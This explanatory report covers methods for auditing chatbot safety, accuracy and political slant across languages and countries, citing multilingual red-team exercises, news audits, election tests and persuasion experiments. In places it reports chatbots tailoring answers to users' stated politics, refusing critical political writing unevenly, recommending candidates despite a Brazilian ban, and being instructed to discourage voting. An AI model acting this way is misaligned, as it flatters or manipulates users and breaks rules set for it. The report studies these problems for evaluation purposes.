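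Measures that require the same label in every language are especially sensitive to grading errors. *IndicSafe* (2026), a test for South Asian languages, reports that a model's answers to the same prompt got different safety labels across languages about 90% of the time. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of mislabeling the answer in each of ten languages, about 40% of prompts would get differing labels even if the answers were equivalent.

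### The joint exercise in ten languages

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise in which government bodies that test AI compared human and automatic grading. Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part. The participants published a first account in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

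The exercise used 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). The participants produced over 6,000 new translations in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to grade the answers. People at the participating institutes then graded the answers too, and their grades overrode the model's.

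On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Answers in other languages tended to score slightly worse than those in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of them. For these two models, the English result was a fair guide to the general level of safety in other languages. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the cause was a real difference in content more than 80% of the time.

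The averages hid larger differences between categories. Scores were lowest on jailbreaking, where only about 50% of at least one model's answers were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, about 8% worse than in the best language for one model and 14% for the other. Scores in French and English differed by only about 1% overall, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking.

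The judge and the human graders disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay, they disagreed in 5% or fewer. The judge did worse in Japanese than in Kiswahili even though far more Japanese text is available, so the amount of text available in a language does not reliably predict how well a judge will do.

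Japan's team published enough detail to calculate the detection rate for 400 answers from each model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Detection rate | 51% | 37% |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |

The judge ranked the two models correctly but missed at least half of the unacceptable answers. An evaluator who needed only the ranking could have relied on the judge, but a regulator that allowed at most 5% unacceptable answers would have wrongly approved the second model.

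Without the human graders, the exercise might have appeared to show that language made little difference. The first account of the exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), says the automatic results looked fairly similar across languages. Human review then found errors in those results, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

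The judge's most common mistake was to treat an opening warning as enough, even when the answer went on to give harmful content. In Farsi, it also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation because a blunt "no" can seem impolite, so a Farsi refusal rate based on this judge would be too low.

The human grades were not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. French and English graders gave different verdicts on answers with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer usable. The Cantonese grader accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure to spread false news. The guidelines allowed this because the answer included a warning, but the grader considered the rule questionable. If graders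 in different countries interpret such a rule differently, the results will show a gap between languages that comes from the graders.

The grader's country matters as well as the language. The Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong variety, but the grader applied the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's work was already out of copyright in Canada, so a request to reproduce *The Waste Land* no longer tested whether the model would infringe copyright.

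Both models often replied in the wrong language. One answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score mostly measures its English answers. Many Telugu answers also counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. A chatbot with a good score on this test might therefore be of little use to a Telugu speaker.

Vij and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the exercise. The results come from a single run in each language, although repeated trials in English and Japanese gave similar totals. There were few graders, with only one each for Telugu and Farsi. The graders could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree and made the judge seem more accurate than it was. Graders could also see the verdicts in a follow-up exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions (*Improving Methodologies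 for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are also old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The five categories don't include election misinformation. The findings about grading should stay useful longer than the scores, because any team could make the same mistakes.

### Separating the model from the language

Even with perfect grading, a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers can reflect several causes. It may do badly in Swahili because it is unsafe in general, because all models are less safe in Swahili, or because certain questions are especially hard to answer safely in Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, published in May 2026, separates these causes with item response theory, a method from exam statistics. The method uses many students' answers to the same questions to estimate each student's ability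 and each question's difficulty together. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct.

The study estimates the probability of a safe answer as:

*P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | the model's general safety |
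| *δ* | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| *β* | the difficulty of the prompt in English |
| *γ* | the difficulty of the language for all models |
| *τ* | the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| *α* | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero there. Suppose *α* is 1, a model's general safety is 2 and a prompt's difficulty is 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is 88%. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of all prompts and a further 0.5 to this one, the chance falls to 73%. A developer could respond to the first 0.5 with more safety training in that language, but would need to look more closely at the prompt to address the second.

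The researchers found that some prompts with a large *τ* had been mistranslated. In Bengali, for example, a question about selling drugs to children became one about selling medicine. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in *τ*. The largest gaps tended to involve theft, weapons and other physical harms. Only three of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps were labeled as conspiracy theories and misinformation, though the test may contain few such prompts.

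Estimating *γ* and *τ* separately requires an assumption, because a language that is harder overall looks the same as one in which every prompt is slightly harder. The researchers chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages and used them as fixed points. In simulations, this selection method worked well when some prompts were harder in other languages and others were easier. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, its fixed points were worse than randomly selected ones.

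The team gave each of 61 configurations 315 prompts in ten languages, repeating each prompt ten times, and collected 1.9 million answers. The configurations were 16 models from five companies at various randomness settings. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese.

That number depends heavily on which models the team included. The 22 comprised all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Different settings of one model also behave alike, so the count of separate models, six out of 16, is more informative. The finding also held on a second set of prompts, where English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, including eight GPT configurations.

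Models might look safer in Bengali because they don't understand the question. The researchers checked this for Grok and found that only 2.2% of its answers showed signs that it hadn't understood. After they removed those answers, 22.3% of Grok's English answers were unsafe, compared with 16.1% in Javanese and 12.5% in Bengali. They don't know why the English answers were unsafe more often.

The formula has no term for the judge, which in this study was GPT-5.2. If the judge missed more unsafe answers in Bengali than in English, models would appear safer in Bengali. Two people checked the judge on 300 answers, only 30 per language, and agreed with it 93% and 97% of the time. But they relied on Google Translate for most languages. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.96 in English and about 0.73 in Bengali.

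Even so, judge error probably doesn't explain the English result. Grok's non-reasoning versions, which answer without working through a problem first, gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. If the true rates were equal, the judge would have had to catch only about half as many unsafe answers in Bengali as in English to produce that difference. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from configurations that did worst in English and confirmed the labels.

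The choice of judge affected the unsafe rates more than the ranking. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini, from 2.8% to 3.6% for DeepSeek, and from 28.8% to 32.7% for the least safe Grok configuration. The three stayed in the same order, as they did with Gemini as the judge.

In the joint exercise, Vij and colleagues found a small average advantage for English, except on privacy. The May 2026 study found that whether English does better or worse depends largely on the model family. These results seem to disagree, but the two studies tested different models on different prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) also concludes that English results don't predict safety in other languages. An evaluator therefore can't take a chatbot's English score and subtract a standard amount for each language.

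A model's general ability in a language isn't a reliable substitute for a safety test. Choi and colleagues compared ten models' scores on a knowledge test with their safety in ten languages. Models gave fewer unsafe answers in languages where they knew more, with a correlation of −0.47. Once the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation almost vanished (−0.03).

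### Rules for checking, repeating and reporting

In each language, human graders should check a random sample of the answers the judge passed, as well as those it flagged. If they check only flagged answers, they will find the judge's false alarms but none of the unsafe answers it missed. In the language B example, the judge flagged 115 answers and passed 885. Graders could check all 115 and find 98 unsafe, then check a random third of the rest, 295 answers, and find about 14 more. Multiplying the 14 by three gives an estimated 42 missed answers, for a total of 140 unsafe answers, or 14% of the 1,000.

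This takes 410 human grades, or about 14 hours for one person at two minutes each. If the team does the same in English, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, just small enough to show that the gap is real. The team can then use the detection and false-alarm rates to correct the scores for later, larger batches of answers.

Evaluators should not assume that a judge's error rates on one chatbot's answers hold for another's. In the Japanese results, applying the first model's detection rate to the second would have given an estimate of 5.4% unacceptable answers, when people found 7.5%. The numbers behind those rates are small, so the difference could be chance, but checking a new sample takes little effort compared with the consequences of a wrong decision. Evaluators should also check a new sample when they use a new version of the judge or a new kind of question.

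Two people should grade each answer independently, without seeing the LLM judge's verdict. At least one should know the target country's law and politics as well as its language. The rubric needs a clear rule for answers that combine a warning with harmful content, and separate labels for answers that are off-topic, unintelligible or in the wrong language. A second LLM judge from another company can help find difficult cases. Graders should check the answers on which the two judges disagree in addition to the random sample, because both judges may miss the same unsafe answer.

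Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run misses some failures. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while ten runs have a 65% chance of catching it. The May 2026 study found that answers varied more between runs in low-resource languages, so those languages need repeated runs most. Repeated runs don't replace new questions, because 30 questions asked ten times each still cover only 30 situations, and the margin of error should reflect that.

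A report should give each language its own line, with the number of questions and runs, the judge's rate, the number of human checks, the detection and false-alarm rates, and the corrected rate with its margin. It should break the results down by type of harm, because an overall average can hide differences that go in opposite directions, as it did for French. It should also state how many answers were in the language of the question, and give results for harmless questions so that readers don't mistake over-refusal for safety. If a team can't afford human checks in a language, it should publish the judge's rate, labeled as uncorrected, and leave that language out of any comparison.

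## Checking what chatbots say about news and politics in each country

To find out what a chatbot tells people in a particular country, researchers have to audit the live product, which may search the web, block some questions and change from month to month.

Two large studies of chatbots' answers about news and politics seem to disagree about how much the country matters. One found serious faults in every country and language it covered. The other found that models give more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with little media freedom.

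### How to audit a live product

An audit team should write down the correct answers before anyone grades the chatbot's. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* for ISD's audit of voting information in ten US states. They used official election websites and recorded deadlines, exceptions and pending legal changes. If graders look up the facts only after reading a chatbot's answer, a fluent but wrong answer can sway them. The team should also date each correct answer, since a court ruling can suddenly change the rules.

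Comparing countries requires matched questions. A question about world events has the same right answer everywhere, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot knows local politics. To test local knowledge, teams can ask the same type of question in every country, such as how to register for the next election. The ISD team did something similar across states, asking seven standard questions on topics such as postal voting and eight about each state's own rules.

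The team should test the version of each chatbot that most people use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested free versions with default settings, starting a new chat for each question. ISD reached five of its six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the filters and instructions in the consumer apps, so its results are a less certain guide to what voters see.

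A blank account is easy to replicate but isn't typical of real users. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news service, describes an evaluation of 21 models in which researchers either gave no political information about the user or presented the user as left-wing or right-wing. All 21 models changed their answers to some degree to match the user's politics. An audit could repeat some of its questions with a stated political view to test how well its blank-account results apply to real users.

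Evaluations should test the effects of language and location separately. If a team in Lisbon asks a chatbot a question in Portuguese and a team in Oslo asks the same question in Norwegian, a difference between the answers could come from the language or the location. Asking in both languages from both cities separates the two effects.

Local journalists or fact-checkers should grade the answers without knowing which product wrote them. They will notice that a minister has left office or that a source is satirical, but graders in one country may be stricter than those in another. To measure that difference, every team can grade the same few dozen translated answers in addition to its own country's answers.

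Finally, the team should repeat the audit. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in a smaller BBC study in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The drop is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show exactly how much the chatbots improved, because the questions changed and the BBC used paid versions of some products the first time.

The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro's *Boca de IA* (2026) tracks how chatbots in Brazil answer the question "who should I vote for?" It tested them in March 2026, before a new electoral rule took effect, and again in May. A company might have changed its product worldwide between the two rounds, so asking the same question in a country without the rule would help show whether the rule caused any change.

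### Faults in every country

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Each broadcaster put 30 core questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Most of the questions were about international stories, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added their own questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The published figures come from the 2,709 answers to core questions.

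The 271 journalists who graded the answers looked for factual errors, claims that the cited sources did not support, opinions presented as facts, opinions wrongly attributed to their broadcaster, and missing context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and some issue in 81%. Several assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. When asked in Portugal who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025.

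The average conceals a wide range. Because the Finnish broadcaster graded answers in both Finnish and Swedish, there were 23 sets of results:

| Significant issue | Average | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% | 17% |

Each set had only about 120 answers, so the results would vary by chance even if the true rate were 45% everywhere. But about 22 of the 23 sets should then fall between 36% and 54%, and the actual range is much too wide to be explained by chance alone. The EBU does not say which broadcaster had which rate, and it warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages. Some of the spread could come from stricter graders, the assistants' weaker skills in some languages, or a broadcaster's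 website that was hard for them to search.

The EBU concludes that the errors are systemic and span all the languages, assistants and organisations involved, so a broadcaster that joined the study later would very probably find serious faults too. The study is weak evidence of how high the error rate would be, since the rate in countries at the top of the range was more than twice the rate in those at the bottom.

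The choice of product made at least as much difference. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of answers, and the other three products in 30–37%. Nearly all of that gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had a significant issue in 72% of answers and the others in 15–24%. All four had significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

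Gemini also made similar sourcing errors in different languages. It often attributed facts to Radio France, Yle or the CBC but gave no link, or linked to a different outlet. Journalists noted such unsupported attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The questions may have encouraged these attributions, because each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. People who don't name an outlet may see fewer of them.

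Even the rate of this fault varied from place to place. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 47% of answers in the BBC's own set, well below its average of 72%. The assistants as a group also included links more often when answering in English. A buyer in another country could therefore have expected Gemini to have a sourcing problem, but could not have used the BBC's figure to estimate how often it would occur.

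The participants were all public service broadcasters, which limits the study. Most were in Europe, with the rest in Canada, the United States and Georgia, and none were in Africa, Latin America or East Asia. The broadcasters removed any technical blocks that kept the assistants from reading their news, so the assistants may have had better material than usual. A chatbot in a country without a well-funded public broadcaster might do worse. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work.

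The checks on the grading would mostly have caught false alarms, not missed issues. The project teams reviewed every significant issue that a journalist had reported, but they don't describe a similar review of the answers that journalists had passed. The true rate of significant issues could therefore be higher than 45%. Such a review would have been slow, because journalists said that checking a single answer could take several hours.

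The same cost makes it hard to measure small differences between countries. With 120 answers per country, two countries would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 760 answers per country.

### From state media to chatbots' answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines whether governments influence chatbots through the text that companies train them on. The first five of its six studies trace the process in China, and the sixth looks for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

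The first study searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. The researchers compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or selected for an app that teaches official doctrine. More than 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

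Companies don't publish what they train their commercial models on, so the second study looked for indirect evidence. The researchers chose 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave models the first ten words and asked them to continue. The GPT and Claude models reproduced the rest almost exactly for 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from other Chinese web pages, which suggests that their training data included the state's text.

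The third study was an experiment in which researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news that the state had scripted, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary web pages. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

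All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with unscripted news about similar subjects, so topic alone can't explain the result.

In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that graders could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers about China and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

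The pattern was stronger in larger models. With a language model as the judge, the figure rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study compared 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Norway. The researchers chose countries that were each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, because text in a language like Spanish or Arabic reflects the media of many countries. They put about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions to four models, in both the national language and English, and a language model judged which answer was more favourable.

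The lower a country scored on media freedom, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern remained when the researchers compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. They ran this study in early 2025 and later got similar results with the newest models available at publication.

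### Why the 37-country result is a correlation

Researchers can't randomly assign countries a free or a controlled press. Countries with little media freedom also tend to differ in wealth, in how much text exists in their languages, and in how their citizens write about their country. Patriotic writers could produce favourable text without state instruction, and critics who have left the country may write in English. Either would create the same pattern.

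Waight and colleagues also asked models about the United States and China and did not find the same trend. This rules out the simpler explanation that models are just more positive in certain languages, because they would then have been more positive about those two countries in those languages too. That leaves explanations specific to what people write about their own government, which include state control but also patriotism.

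The China studies support state control as the explanation because they test each step separately. The first finds text from the state in public training data, the second finds signs of it in commercial models, and the third shows that adding such text changes a model's answers. The fourth and fifth find the expected difference between languages in products that people use. For the other 37 countries, there is evidence only for this last step. It would be useful to repeat the first and third studies for, say, Vietnamese or Turkish.

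The China work also has weak points. Llama 2 is a small model, and it was trained on the state's text last, when training examples probably have the most influence. Commercial models are trained on far more varied text and then trained further on how to respond. The comparison between languages counts how often one answer is more favourable, but not by how much. A more favourable answer can still be accurate, and the English answer isn't necessarily neutral.

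### Refusing to criticise governments

A third study, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found a difference between countries even when the language stayed the same. The Board asked ten models about leaders and institutions in ten places, always in English and from an internet address in Australia. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

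The models refused to write a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. Some refusals mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the king, which don't apply to someone in Australia. Others cited a general policy against criticising world leaders, although the same model had written flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles.

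Euronews covered the study in *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). "Western" doesn't quite fit, since three of the five permissive places are Chile, Japan and Taiwan. Taiwan was also an exception to the pattern, with the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

The results don't show a general preference for authoritarian governments. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, the refusal rate was 41% for both permissive and restrictive governments, and the models that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive ones. They were also less likely to answer that there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, often because of the danger to protesters. A refusal to write a flyer might likewise come from caution about a user's safety, but the Board could not determine the cause. It also tested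 the models through developer interfaces, not the apps.

### Which faults travel with the product

These studies can all be right, because they changed different things:

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | What a gap can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | language, location and graders | the 30 core questions | any of the three |
| Waight and colleagues, sixth study | language, within each country's questions | the question | text in that language |
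| Oversight Board | the country in the question | English, an Australian address | how models treat that country |

The EBU study did not score how favourable answers were to a government, and most of its questions were about foreign news. Its participants came mostly from countries with fairly free media, where Waight and colleagues found little slant. Only eight countries were in both studies. The EBU's finding of serious errors in every country it studied is therefore not evidence that slant is the same everywhere.

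Most sourcing errors seem to come from a product's design: how it searches, when it adds links and whether it checks that a source supports a claim. Companies sell much the same product in many countries, so these errors recur across them. Slant depends more on the text that a country's media produce, and it can differ between two languages in the same product. The refusals that the Board found concern particular countries but affect anyone who asks, including an English speaker on another continent.

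This division isn't perfect, because web search is part of the chatbot, but its results depend on local media and what else is available in the language. When the Czech broadcaster asked why President Zelensky doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Asked in French how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy.

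NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the company NewsGuard, found that chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories from foreign states and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than those results. A chatbot that rejects false stories can still be slanted, for example by describing a president more warmly in one language than in another.

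Slant matters most where a chatbot could otherwise be an independent source. If the state controls the newspapers and a chatbot was trained largely on their text, people who turn to it for an outside view may get a milder version of the official one. Finding out whether this changes what they believe requires experiments on people.

An evaluator can use foreign audits to decide which sourcing faults to look for first, then estimate how common they are with a local sample. The evaluator also needs to test for slant in the national language, even if the chatbot did well elsewhere. The simplest test is to ask the chatbot the same questions about the government in the national language and in English, then have graders choose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each came from. If they choose the national-language answer on 40 to 60 of 100 questions, the difference could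 easily be chance.

### Election information

Voting rules are a good subject for audits because most questions about them have one right answer. One of the largest audits is the US test that McQue reported, in which about 14% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the project had collected 151,872 answers from seven products by late October, covering voting and the candidates in 63 close races.

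Error rates depended more on which chatbot a voter used than on what the voter asked. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot, and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

ISD's June 2026 audit got a similar overall result using different questions and mostly different products. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete.

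The ISD audit also comes closest to a controlled test of language, because ISD asked the models the same questions about the same states in English and Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. All six models did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. To check that the grading had not caused the difference, analysts reread 300 answers side by side from the cases with the largest gaps.

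Spanish speakers were more likely to get an answer that left out a deadline or a required document. A test that used only questions containing false claims, for example about voting machines, would have missed this gap, because the models rejected those claims about equally often in both languages. Both groups live under the same election laws, so differences between countries can't explain the gap. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that other languages have similar gaps, but they did not test any.

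In Brazil, the main concern has been advice on whom to vote for. The country's electoral court banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates before the 2026 election, even if a user asks. AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still did so in tests a few weeks later. ChatGPT named two politicians as "technically" the best options.

The campaign group Ekō later reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI had recommended candidates and given false or misleading information about the election. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, summarises the findings but gives no error rate.

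In NPR's test before the US midterms, four of five chatbots, when pressed, produced lists of candidates to vote for. Chatbots also did this in Brazil, but there it broke a specific rule, so an evaluator can't assume that a judgement made in one country applies in the other, even when the behaviour is the same.

The audit in Hungary dealt with a harder problem, because advice on how to vote has no official right answer. For Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report from a European civil liberties group, researchers wrote sets of political beliefs that each matched one party's positions, so that party was the right answer. Before the April 2026 election, they gave these to ChatGPT and Gemini and asked which party fitted best. Neither system gave reliable guidance. The method would work in any country where parties publish clear positions, and graders don't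 need an opinion about the parties to use it.

The audits asked about different things, so they can't show whether chatbots give wrong voting information more often in Brazil or Hungary than in the United States. ISD's seven standard questions would be a good starting point for a comparison, since they already work across states with different laws. Election officials in each country could supply the right answers and add questions about their own rules. If each team also asked its questions in a second language, as ISD did, the results would show how much of any gap between countries came from language.

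## Measuring how far chatbots change people's views in different countries

An audit can show that a chatbot describes a president more kindly in one language than in another, but researchers have to experiment on people to find out whether reading the description makes them like the president more. In most of these experiments, researchers instruct the chatbot to persuade, so the results show what a campaign or a company could do deliberately. They are weaker evidence about how an ordinary chatbot influences people by accident.

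A change of mind, like a drop in approval of a government, isn't a societal harm in itself, because it may come from learning accurate facts. Researchers therefore need to check both what the chatbot told people and what people thought afterwards.

### The standard persuasion experiment

Participants first rate their view on an issue, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a chatbot that argues for one side, one that argues for the other, or, in some experiments, one that discusses something unrelated. Participants chat for a few minutes and rate their view again. Researchers compare the groups, as in a deactivation experiment. The initial ratings make the estimate more precise because people's opinions differ a lot to begin with.

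Researchers can report either how far each chatbot moved people or the gap between the two groups afterward, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50 on a scale from 0 (strong support for candidate A) to 100 (strong support for candidate B). After the conversations, the group that talked to A's chatbot averages 45 and the group that talked to B's averages 55. Each chatbot moved people by 5 points, but the gap between the groups is 10.

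### The US, Canadian and Polish elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran this kind of experiment before three national elections. American participants named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them in choosing a president, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In Canada the chatbots favoured Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they favoured Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

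The chatbots' standard instructions were to be respectful and use facts. These are the results under those instructions, with the Canadian and Polish dates from the news service Science in Poland:

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | two months before the 2024 vote | last week before the 2025 vote | last two weeks before the 2025 vote |
| People compared | 2,306 | 766 | 523 |
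| Subject | policy for half, personality for half | policy | policy |
| Chatbot | one system of several AI agents | GPT, DeepSeek or Llama | GPT or DeepSeek |
| Instructions for the other side's voters | persuade them, and discourage them from voting | persuade them | persuade them |
| Gap between the two groups | 2.9 points | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |

In Canada and Poland, each of the four chatbots moved voters' ratings by about five points, which left a gap of about ten points between people who talked to opposing chatbots. Press accounts often give the ten-point figure without explaining that it measures this gap. For example, Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that the chatbots shifted voters' ratings by ten points on average.

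Other accounts cover only the voters a chatbot was trying to win over, who moved further than those already on its side. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that these voters shifted by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* puts the equivalent American shifts at 3.9 points towards Harris and 1.5 towards Trump.

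The American result was therefore smaller on either measure, but the conditions differed. Half the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities. Lin and colleagues' regression results imply a gap of about 1.9 points for these conversations and 3.8 for those about policy. The fairest comparison is thus between 3.8 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland, a ratio of roughly 2.6 instead of 3.5. The remaining difference is too large to be due to chance.

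The effect had the same direction in both countries as in the United States, but its size differed. A Polish election official who relied on the American figure would have underestimated the effect in Poland by more than half.

### Why the American effect was smaller

The most likely explanation is that Americans had already made up their minds, particularly about Trump. A statistical model based mainly on people's initial preferences explains 94% of the variation in Americans' preferences after the conversation, compared with just under 80% in Canada and Poland.

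An experiment within the United States also supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong initial view, the gap between the two groups was 22.7 points, more than twice the Canadian and Polish figures. The chatbots' effects therefore differed more between two American votes than between the three national elections. Part of the difference arises because the 22.7-point figure leaves out people with strong views, but even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the proposal compared with similar people who talked to a control chatbot.

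Differences between models probably matter less. In Canada, the three models had similar effects. In Poland, the gap was 11.3 points with DeepSeek and 7.6 with GPT, but that difference could be due to chance. Even the Polish GPT figure is twice the American figure for policy conversations.

The chatbots' instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation for the difference between countries. In the American experiment, the chatbots had to win over a candidate's opponents and discourage them from voting, which may have made their message confusing. Lin and colleagues dropped the second instruction in Canada and Poland. They also suggest that persuasion may be easier where voters choose among several parties.

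Trust in AI doesn't explain the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 54 in the American sample, 42 in the Canadian and 58 in the Polish. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, so Canadians should have changed their views less than Americans.

The chatbots in Poland argued in Polish and changed people's views almost as much as the ones in Canada did. But models have plenty of digital text in Polish to learn from, so this is weak evidence about languages with less, such as Hausa or Quechua.

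The comparison between countries exists partly because of peer review. The original manuscript of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* covered only the two American votes, and the published review file shows that one referee listed "a U.S.-centric focus" among its limitations. Lin and colleagues added Canada and Poland in revision because both had elections coming up and members of the team knew the countries. Many conditions differ between the three experiments because the team had not designed them as a comparison.

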